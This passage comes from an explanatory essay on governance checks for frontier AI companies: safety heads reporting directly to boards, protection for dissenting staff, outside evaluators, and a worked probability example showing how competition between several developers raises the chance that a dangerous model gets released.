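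The need for direct reporting to directors is well established, because powerful chief executives can withhold information. None of the studies tested whether direct reporting solves the problem, so that is less certain. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its policy has required regular briefings for the trustees since April 2026, and the company shares unredacted risk reports with much of its staff. But the company still writes the reports, and Williams and Freund object that it is largely "grading its own homework". Directors could ask the head of safety to report to them without the chief executive present, and could require that no one dismiss that person without the directors' consent, though a chief executive might respond by telling the safety team less.

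The case for protecting dissent is mostly theoretical, because averaging colleagues' opinions helps only if those opinions are independent. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and in February 2026 it expanded the reporting channels under its policy against retaliation. Such protection helps people who already disagree, but it does little if the company hires people who think alike or if staff own shares that would lose value because of a delay.

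Outside evaluators are less likely to make the same mistakes as the company, though there is little direct evidence on this. Credit ratings are an unreliable restraint on acquisitions, and they measure only the risk to lenders, whereas evaluators of AI models would need to assess the risk to the public.

The companies seem to accept the idea of outside evaluation. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and that Altman had promised to match this. A company that chooses and pays its evaluators can avoid strict ones, so it matters that Anthropic's trustees can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Evaluators also need enough time, and their findings will have little effect unless they reach someone with a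 veto.

None of these measures removes the pressure from rivals. Suppose five developers each consider releasing an equally dangerous model, and a single reviewer at each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, as in the earlier screening example. If the reviewers' errors are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one company releases its model. Requiring a second approval at one company lowers that chance only to 78 per cent, while requiring it at all five lowers it to 38 per cent.

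A law could apply the rule to all developers. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but this is much weaker than requiring them to obtain approval. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes companies cannot solve this problem separately, it should campaign harder for stronger rules. The difficulty is that political institutions move slowly, as Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
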